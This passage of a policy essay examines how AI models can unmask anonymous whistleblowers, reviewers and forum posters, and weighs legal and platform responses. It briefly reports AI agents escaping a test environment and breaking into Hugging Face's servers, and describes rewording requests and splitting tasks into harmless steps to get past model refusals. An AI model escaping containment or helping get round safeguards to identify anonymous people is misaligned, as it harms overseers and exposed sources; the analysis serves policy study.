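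Employers can also mark each copy of a document. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had one or two spaces after each sentence, in a different pattern for each person. Seventeen sentence breaks allow 2¹⁷, or 131,072, patterns, enough for a very large company. Retyping or summarising the text removes the mark, but quoting it exactly preserves it.

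Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026), written for corporate compliance staff, notes that many organisations assume they will never identify the source of a leak, even though workplaces are more heavily documented than ever. Searching those documents by hand takes time, but AI can now do much of the searching.

In February 2026, Palazzolo reported in *Source*, for the technology news site The Information, that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers by comparing news articles with access logs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the model the text of an article, and it can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The report relies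 on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the method has ever caught anyone.

The method compares facts and access, so it works even when the article contains none of the source's own words. Suppose an article contains three facts from three different documents, which 300, 120 and 60 of a company's 5,000 staff have opened. If people opened documents at random, the expected number who had opened all three would be

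5,000 × (300/5,000) × (120/5,000) × (60/5,000) ≈ 0.09,

so anyone who had opened all three would stand out. In practice, people who work on a project open all of its documents, and the overlap might be 40 people. The method also misses a source who heard the facts over lunch, and in that case everyone it lists is innocent.

Style analysis is most useful after records have narrowed the pool. Suppose logs leave six possible leakers, as they did in Winner's case, and the employer obtains an anonymous note by the leaker. With the test from the earlier example, a flagged person would be the author about 95% of the time, compared with 65% in the pool of 50. But the six may be a team who edit each other's drafts and use the same jargon. If the false match rate among them were 10%, the figure would fall to 64%. The employer also seldom sees such a note, because the leaker sends it to a journalist.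 Hotline reports and public posts give the employer much more text to analyze.

### Fears about surveillance at ICE

Staff at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have worried about a similar tool. *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the agency's acting director, David Venturella, emailed all employees at the end of August 2026 to announce a "Doxing Mitigation Initiative", meant to stop outsiders from publishing the identities of ICE personnel. The email named the security company ZeroFox as the supplier. ICE's parent department had signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox in July for software to support ICE's operations and investigations.

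ZeroFox sells AI software that searches social media and the dark web for leaked data. An anonymous ICE official told The Intercept, "It sounds like inside surveillance," and feared that the agency would use the software to find whistleblowers and critics of the administration. The official had some grounds for concern, because ZeroFox has previously identified and categorised people involved in political activism, including during the 2015 unrest in Baltimore after a police killing.

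No evidence shows that ICE has used the software this way. Neither the contract nor the email explains how the initiative will work, and neither ICE nor ZeroFox answered Loftus's questions. Software that searches the web for agents' home addresses would also find posts by people who work at the agency, but nobody has reported that the product can link an unsigned post to an employee.

ICE employees gave the announcement itself to The Intercept. Venturella had sent it to everyone, so a log of who had opened it would have been almost useless for finding the sources. Unless the agency had marked the copies, any employee could have been one of them.

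### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers are easier to identify than most employees. There are few of them, and fewer still work on any one problem. They publish papers and blog posts under their own names, so language models have often learned their writing styles. Many also have reason to publish criticism anonymously, because they study the companies that employ them or fund their work.

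Anyone who can use a public model can therefore try to name the author of an unsigned text. Desai and colleagues report that models rarely refuse such requests. The researchers expect that staying anonymous in peer review and on forums will keep getting harder, especially if someone combines their method with web search and a comparison of accounts across platforms.

The risk is clearest in peer review. Conferences hide reviewers' names from authors so that, for example, a doctoral student can recommend rejecting a paper from a laboratory she hopes to join. The laboratory has no access logs that would reveal her, only the review itself. But in the ICML test, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for more than half of the private reviews. Wrong guesses also do harm, because the authors may hold a grudge against someone who never read their paper.

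Forum posts are a similar case. Many safety researchers discuss their work on LessWrong, where members can post under any name. Posting one criticism from a new account hides little if the author has published dozens of signed posts on the same subject. Nobody has measured how often models would identify such an author. The ICML reviews are probably a better guide than the Reddit test, which would have counted a new account as unknown even if its owner was famous.

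In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names, four of them listed as current OpenAI employees and two as former ones. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. A few weeks earlier, Kelsey Piper, the journalist Claude later identified from 125 words of her writing, had reported that OpenAI could take back the vested shares of former staff who refused to sign such an agreement.

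A style comparison would have revealed almost nothing about the six anonymous signatories, because signing a letter provides no sample of the signer's writing. Analysing the letter would point to its drafters, who may be among the people who signed openly. An employer trying to identify the four current employees would have had to start with the staff it knew were worried. If all four had been among 40 such people, each of the 40 would have had a one in ten chance of being a signatory. The anonymous signatories faced a greater risk of being identified by the people who collected the signatures, or through a message they had sent about the letter on a work account.

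Researchers can also protect themselves by signing together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, among them its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI can hardly punish that many employees for publicly agreeing with its chief scientist. Anonymity matters more for statements like the 2024 letter, which criticised the companies' own conduct.

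### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but it didn't disclose the specific violations.

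The three give a different account. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. He says the company told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to human monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

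OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, Forlini reports. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They say the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. An access log would record an accidental click in the same way as a deliberate one, so if her account is right, the log correctly identified her but gave a misleading picture of what she did.

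Neither account involves style analysis. All three worked under their own names, and the dispute is about contacts with outsiders and access to a mailbox, which ordinary company records would show. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. The company says it ran an investigation but has published none of the evidence, and the three have an interest in presenting their conduct as normal.

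There were also rumours of leaks. On 1 September The Information published an article about an OpenAI model whose design might make it harder to monitor. In their letter the three deny being the source, say they don't know who was, and argue that the article undermined their own work. They also mention allegations about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at the company had raised with them. They can deny a leak but can't easily prove that somebody else was responsible, and an innocent person flagged by a style test would have a similar problem.

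Korbak et al. write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If staff can't tell which open conversations are allowed, more of them may write anonymously, and most of that writing will resemble what they have already published.

### Advice to sources and the demand for anonymity

SecureDrop is software that newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. In September 2026 its developer, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, changed the guidance it asks newsrooms to give sources. SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* advises people not to use chatbots to research a disclosure or prepare material for it, and not to use search engines while logged in, because "your prompt and search histories may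 be used against you". It recommends Tor Browser for everything connected with whistleblowing. The site already advised sources not to use work computers.

The warning covers the risk of being identified through records, not through writing style. A writer who disguises their style with a chatbot can add to the risk from records, because the chatbot's provider receives the original draft. This is a particular problem for staff at AI companies, since an OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT to rewrite a complaint about OpenAI would be sending the draft to their employer.

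Keating (2026), in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, writes that anonymous reporting has increased or stayed high in recent years, reversing an earlier move towards named reports. He expects this to continue because of job insecurity and fear of retaliation. He cites data from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting hotlines, on more than two million reports from over 4,000 organisations.

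"Increased or stayed high" covers two different trends, and there is little evidence for the cause. Keating is an employment lawyer writing an opinion piece, and counts of hotline reports don't show why people withheld their names. He gives no reason to think that employees are reacting to AI. Many employees may not realise that a typed report gives the employer both a sample of their writing and a description of events that few people witnessed.

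### Whether style or records are the greater danger

The cases support the view that records and motive have always been a greater danger than writing style. Printing logs and an email led investigators to Winner, OpenAI's reported tool looks for who had access to a fact, and the dispute over the three dismissals concerns mailboxes and messages. None of these cases depended on identifying anyone by their writing. But public cases are a biased sample, because an employer that identified a critic from their style would have little reason to announce it and could look for a more conventional reason to dismiss them.

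Anonymity is closer to being lost for safety researchers with years of signed papers than for whistleblowers who have published nothing. A nurse or a warehouse worker with no published writing is still unknown to the models, and an employer would have to build its own comparison from work emails, with the error rates described above. For a published safety researcher, the text of an unsigned review or post is now more likely to give them away than any log, because the text is public and the logs belong to somebody else. Even these researchers still have some anonymity, since the best model failed on almost half of the ICML reviews. But a failure doesn't mean the writer is safe, because someone who already suspects a particular person needs much less from the model.

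Good security habits also protect a source better against logs than against analysis of their writing style. A careful source who uses a personal computer and Tor, and retypes documents, can leave an employer's records nearly empty. But a detailed technical criticism still shows the source's own reasoning, even after paraphrasing. Companies also tend to delete access logs after a few months or years, whereas an unsigned post from 2024 stays online, and anyone can run it through each new model.

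## Which policy responses hold up

A rule against unmasking people has to work on a manager who pastes an anonymous complaint into a chatbot at home and tells nobody. Four questions help to test the responses that lawmakers, platforms and AI companies have tried or proposed:

- Does it cover the signal, whether that is writing, voice, gait or typing rhythm?
- Does it bind the person who does the identifying?
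- Can anyone notice a breach?
- Does it still work once the reference data or the trained model exists?

### What counts as biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and British law define biometric data broadly, in the same words. According to PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, the information must be personal data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. A voice recording therefore becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify the speaker. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, gives voice, gait and the hand movements of someone signing their name as behavioural examples. Typing rhythm fits equally well.

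Whether writing style counts as biometric data is less clear. Preferring "whilst" to "while" is behaviour, and computing an authorship embedding is technical processing, but the usual examples all concern the body. This matters because the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If style isn't biometric data, an employer who compares an unsigned post with staff emails is still processing personal data, but needs only an ordinary legal ground. It can argue that its interest in finding the author outweighs the author's interest in staying anonymous.

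The GDPR also covers more data as identification gets cheaper. The ICO's *Key data protection concepts*, guidance from the UK regulator, tells organisations to consider all the means that they or anyone else are likely to use to identify someone, taking cost into account. A collection of posts that was too expensive to link to names in 2015 may be personal data now that an AI agent can try to link them for a few dollars per profile.

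Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 is narrower. It defines a biometric identifier as a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes "writing samples, written signatures, photographs" and several other things. The legislators probably had handwriting in mind when they excluded writing samples, but the definition wouldn't cover writing style even without that exclusion. The list also omits gait and typing rhythm.

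Texas has an almost identical list. Its biometric law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing an identifier for a commercial purpose. An AI statute that took effect in January 2026 added that a recording on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public. That protects someone whom a stranger filmed. It does much less for a speaker who posted their own conference talk, which can now be used to identify them as the voice of an anonymous podcast. The 2026 statute also restricts how Texas government bodies use AI to identify people from biometric data without consent, where that would violate their rights.

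California's consumer privacy law covers behavioural data more clearly than any other American statute, listing "keystroke patterns or rhythms, gait patterns or rhythms" alongside voice recordings. It mostly gives people rights to see, delete and limit the use of such data, and does not forbid companies from collecting it.

| Law | Writing style | Voice | Gait | Typing rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
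| GDPR | Personal data; biometric status unsettled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois BIPA | No | Yes | No | No |
| Texas biometric law | No | Yes | No | No |
| California privacy law | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These laws bind some actors much better than others. BIPA applies to individuals as well as companies but exempts government bodies and most banks. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor people in Europe, but fines against them can be hard to collect. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database from web photos, close to €100 million, and it has largely not paid. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, which may cover a stalker who identifies a blogger, unless he names the blogger in public.

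Private lawsuits help with enforcement. Anyone whose voiceprint a company takes in breach of BIPA can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the breach was reckless or intentional, without showing any other harm. But they have to find out first, and Rite Aid used face recognition for eight years without telling its customers. Security exceptions can also remove much of the protection, as in Australia, where a tribunal sided with Bunnings on consent.

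### The EU's limits on remote identification

The EU's AI Act regulates the use of biometric systems as well as the data. Recital 15, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features and lists voice, gait and "keystrokes characteristics", but not writing style. The definition also requires a comparison with a reference database. A language model that identifies an author from its weights has no such database, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if style counted as a biometric feature.

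Since 2 February 2025, the Act's strictest rule has banned police from using real-time remote identification in public places. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to stop imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and a country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The ban covers police cameras that match gaits live, but not identification by employers or casinos, or a detective's search of last week's footage.

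The Act classes remote identification outside the ban as "high-risk", which does not prohibit it but brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is close to what Foodstuffs did in its supermarkets. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (European Parliament, 2026). That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until the duties apply, the only part of the Act that directly restricts remote identification is the ban on live use by police.

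Under guidance from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the high-risk category will cover searching a media archive for a particular voice and matching a recording against a database of voiceprints, but not checking a customer's identity at a bank login. The rules also apply on private property, so an employer that compared an anonymous podcast with recordings of its staff could hardly claim to be exempt because the search didn't take place in public.

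Two of the guidance's exclusions are more worrying. A camera used to spot banned visitors at a stadium entrance does not count as remote, because visitors actively step in front of it. By that reasoning, the high-risk rules would also not cover the system used to turn lawyers away from Madison Square Garden. Software that follows a suspect between cameras by clothing colour and body outline is also excluded, if it extracts no biometric features. Many gait systems start from the body's outline, so a supplier would have some incentive to describe its gait system as mere tracking.

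The Act binds suppliers who sell into the EU wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It exempts national security and people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Its ban on building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping covers only faces, so a company that scraped conference talks to build a voice database would not breach that ban, though it would still have to consider the GDPR.

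### Platform limits and deletion

Websites can make it harder to copy users' posts in bulk by limiting automated requests, detecting scraping and restricting bulk exports, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. These measures help more against large searches than small ones. If a forum limited each visitor to 1,000 profiles a day, copying the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in the paper's test would take 89 days, or one day for somebody using 89 logins. An employer comparing an unsigned post with the public accounts of 50 employees would finish within minutes and never reach the limit.

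Access limits also come late, because copies of old posts are already in web archives and training sets. Some platforms sell access to more posts. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024.

Deletion has a similar weakness. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a website can comply by removing their posts, but this doesn't change models already trained on them. EU data protection authorities consider that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so in principle a regulator can order changes to it. Such an order could change a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not copies of weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

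Public writing has already been collected, but deleting posts still helps against future models and agents that search the live web. Deletion works far better for signals held in one organisation's database. After HMRC deleted five million voiceprints, nobody could search them. Deleting most gait galleries and keystroke logs would have the same effect, since an employer or a casino would hold the only copy. BIPA requires companies to destroy identifiers once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. For voice, gait and typing, rules on collection and retention can therefore prevent harm that no later rule could undo.

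### Refusals by AI companies

A chatbot could decline to say who wrote a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named no author for 6.9% of texts and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%, the highest rates among the models tested. Most of these cases were not refusals. In 151 of them, Fable 5.2 analysed the text and concluded that the author was anonymous, usually because it had too little evidence. It declined the task in 11 cases, and Anthropic's filters blocked another 24. Of the model's own 162 answers, only 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

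Companies could raise these refusal rates. The same model gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface (API). The difference shows that the setting around a model strongly affects how often it answers, though it doesn't show that the coding tool refuses for good reasons. Even a 26% refusal rate would be a weak barrier, because a searcher can switch to the API.

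The more basic problem is that users can reword a request that a model would refuse. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 typically rejected only overt requests to unmask an author, and often went ahead when they asked it to compare an article's style with that of known authors. That model dates from April 2025, so the exact behaviour is out of date, but the difficulty remains because literary scholars and teachers checking for plagiarism also need to compare styles. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic for the same reason. Their pipeline breaks identification into summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless to the company that supplies the model.

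Monitoring accounts may work better than judging single requests. It would catch mass searches, such as an account submitting 5,000 forum profiles in a week. It would miss a manager trying to find out who wrote one complaint, because a single request would look like a curious reader asking who wrote a poem.

The EU now has a legal template for forcing companies to install safeguards, though it does not cover the naming of anonymous authors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, includes general-purpose systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation suggests measures such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and requires safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them.

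Legislators could extend the design to unmasking, but it would fit less well. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a fake nude of an unwilling person, so a supplier can block the whole category. But attribution has many legitimate uses, and a supplier can't tell from a text whether its author wanted to stay anonymous.

Refusals offer even less protection with open-weight models, because anyone can download one, run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. For now the protection comes from these models' weaker memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised few of the ICML reviewers, but it is a small, fast model, and the team did not test the strongest open models on authorship. On a different task, deciding whether people or AI had supplied a text's ideas and prose, the best open model scored 63%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, a leading closed model from 2025,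 and 91% for the current leaders. If authorship follows the same pattern, a downloadable model might match today's best in a year or so.

In Wen and Li's test, the gap had already closed for identification from personal details, because the agent finds the facts on the web instead of relying on what the model memorized. Refusals by a few companies can therefore delay casual searchers, but they cannot be the main defence.

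### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower protection laws apply regardless of how an employer identified the person. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids organisations to disclose a whistleblower's identity without consent to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle the report. The duty also covers any other information from which someone could deduce that identity, directly or indirectly. Given the results on peer reviews, this plainly includes the report's wording. A handler who forwards the full text to the manager it criticises is giving that manager a sample of the whistleblower's writing style.

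Handlers can easily make a reporter harder to identify by passing on a summary instead of the original text. Even a plain AI paraphrase hid the identities of many of the volunteer peer reviewers. A summary of only the allegations would probably hide more, though it would still reveal which events the reporter had witnessed.

The directive also bans retaliation, including threats and attempts. If a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. People who report anonymously get the same protection if somebody later identifies them. The directive covers only listed areas of EU law, but since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act. It protects disclosures to the press or the public only under certain conditions, for example when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. It will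 usually not protect an employee who criticises their company on a forum.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees or using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on other laws.

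SB 53 also sets a high bar for safety warnings. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the danger must be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 of any scale. But the law doesn't prohibit trying to identify who used the anonymous channel.

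The United States has no federal whistleblower statute written for employees of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In August 2026 the proposal was still waiting for a vote.

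Sayidali and colleagues use the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face to show the gap. They find it unclear whether an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government would have had protection.

All of these laws are hard to use for someone who reported anonymously. To sue for retaliation, the reporter has to reveal that they wrote the report. In the United States they usually also need evidence that the employer knew or suspected it. An employer that identified them with a private chatbot query can deny that it did. Even when the employee's identity is known, the motive for a dismissal is hard to prove, as the dispute over OpenAI's three safety researchers shows. The directive's presumption against the employer helps by removing much of this burden.

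A colleague the software wrongly flags may have even less protection, because they never reported anything. In 2016 the US Supreme Court allowed a police officer to sue after his superiors demoted him because they mistakenly believed he supported a political candidate. That ruling rests on the constitutional rights of government employees, but a legislature could give private employees similar protection by banning retaliation against anyone the employer believes to be a whistleblower.

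### Punishing the attempt

The Barclays case shows how a rule against trying to identify an anonymous author can work. In June 2016 the British bank received anonymous letters criticising its recruitment of a senior employee. Jes Staley, the chief executive, had worked with the man before and considered the criticism unfair. He asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of the letters. They sought help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author. The board learned of the search in early 2017, after an employee raised a concern about it.

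In May 2018 Britain's two financial regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The regulators held that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have left the matter to others. They did not need to show that he had found the author or punished anybody.

Spain's 2023 whistleblower law treats any act that tends to reveal an anonymous reporter's identity as a very serious offence, even if the identity never comes out. Companies face fines of up to €1 million. In Britain, it is a crime to re-identify de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. This would cover identifying people from published interview transcripts that an organisation had de-identified, but probably not unmasking a blogger who chose their own pseudonym, because no organisation de-identified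 the blog.

One argument for punishing any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower is that the rule covers every signal and method. A manager breaks it whether he uses stylometry, door footage, printer logs or a handwriting expert, so lawmakers need not update it for each new model. The rule also covers harms that a ban on retaliation misses. A search can cast suspicion on innocent colleagues, and employees who know their employer runs such searches may stay silent, which leaves nothing to retaliate against.

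Its main weakness is that private searches are hard to detect. Staley needed a security department and a foreign agency to look for the letter's author, and one of the people who knew about the search objected. A chief executive today could paste the letter into a chatbot without involving anyone else. Staley's fine and lost bonus came to about £1.14 million. If a private search had a one-in-50 chance of being discovered, the expected cost would be about £23,000, which would do little to deter someone on his pay.

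Employers also object that they have good reasons to look for leakers. A leak may contain customers' medical records, trade secrets or unpublished accounts, and the law sometimes obliges a company to investigate. This is a strong objection to a ban on all identification, but a weaker one to a ban on identifying people who made protected reports. Leaks and protected reports are hard to separate, because an employee who sends a newspaper evidence of a safety failure may have sent trade secrets in the same file. A company could call every disclosure a leak and say it discovered the whistleblower by accident.

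Procedural rules can narrow this loophole. A law could require someone the disclosure does not criticise to approve each leak inquiry, and require the company to record its reason, the methods it used and the people it checked. An unrecorded search would then itself be a breach, and a court could ask a company that dismissed an employee how it came to suspect them. The records would also give companies some evidence when they had acted properly. A manager could still search for the source with an open-weight model on a laptop, but acting on the result through the company would be risky.

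Fraud control needs a different exception. Banks compare voices and typing rhythms to protect customers, and banning this would help thieves. Most of these comparisons only check that people are who they claim to be, so they unmask nobody. Searches for known fraudsters do unmask people, as do a forum's searches for a banned harasser who has returned under a new name. A law can permit these searches for a specified kind of misconduct, provided that the operator does not reuse the data. Without that condition, a bank that holds voiceprints for security could use them to identify an employee who spoke anonymously on the radio.

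Journalists and researchers would need exceptions as well. Reporters sometimes have good reason to name a powerful person behind an unsigned text, and nobody can measure the risk of re-identification without attempting it. Britain's re-identification offence has a public interest defence. It also has a defence for people who test how well de-identification works, if they report any success promptly and, where feasible, within 72 hours. Li told Anthropic about the interview transcripts a day after their release, which would have met that deadline.

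### How the responses compare

The table ranks the responses from strongest to weakest by how well they do on the four questions. The order is a judgement, since no study has compared them.

| Response | Covers the signal | Binds the actor | Breach can come to light | Works once data or model exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation, with the burden of proof on the employer | All four | Employers | Often: the employee sees the harm, though the motive is open to dispute | Yes |
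| Ban on trying to identify a protected reporter | All four | Employers and their staff | Sometimes: needs a witness or a required record | Yes |
| Limits on collecting and keeping biometric data | Voice; gait and typing in some places; rarely writing | Companies within reach of the regulator | Sometimes: hidden systems can run for years | Yes, if one organisation holds the data |
| EU rules on remote identification | Voice, gait and typing | Police now; other users from December 2027 | Partly: suppliers and users must keep records | Yes, for use within the EU |
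| Platform access limits | Public posts and recordings | Bulk collectors | Yes for mass copying, no for a few profiles | No, for existing copies |
| Deletion of public posts | Public posts and recordings | The website that holds them | Yes: anyone can check the site | Only against live search and future models |
| Refusals by AI companies | Mostly writing | Users of that company's models | Rarely: reworded requests look harmless | No, once an open model does as well |

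The two strongest responses regulate what an employer may do with identification technology, not the technology itself, so they still apply when the models improve. But they help few people because they cover only employers. A doctoral student whose anonymous review angers a prominent laboratory has no employer to sue. A conference could forbid authors to try to identify their reviewers and expel those it catches, but an author can try it privately in a few minutes with only the review and a chatbot. Employment rules also do not protect a blogger from a stalker, or a dissident from a government that writes the law. All three have to rely on the responses in the lower half of the table and on defences they can use themselves.
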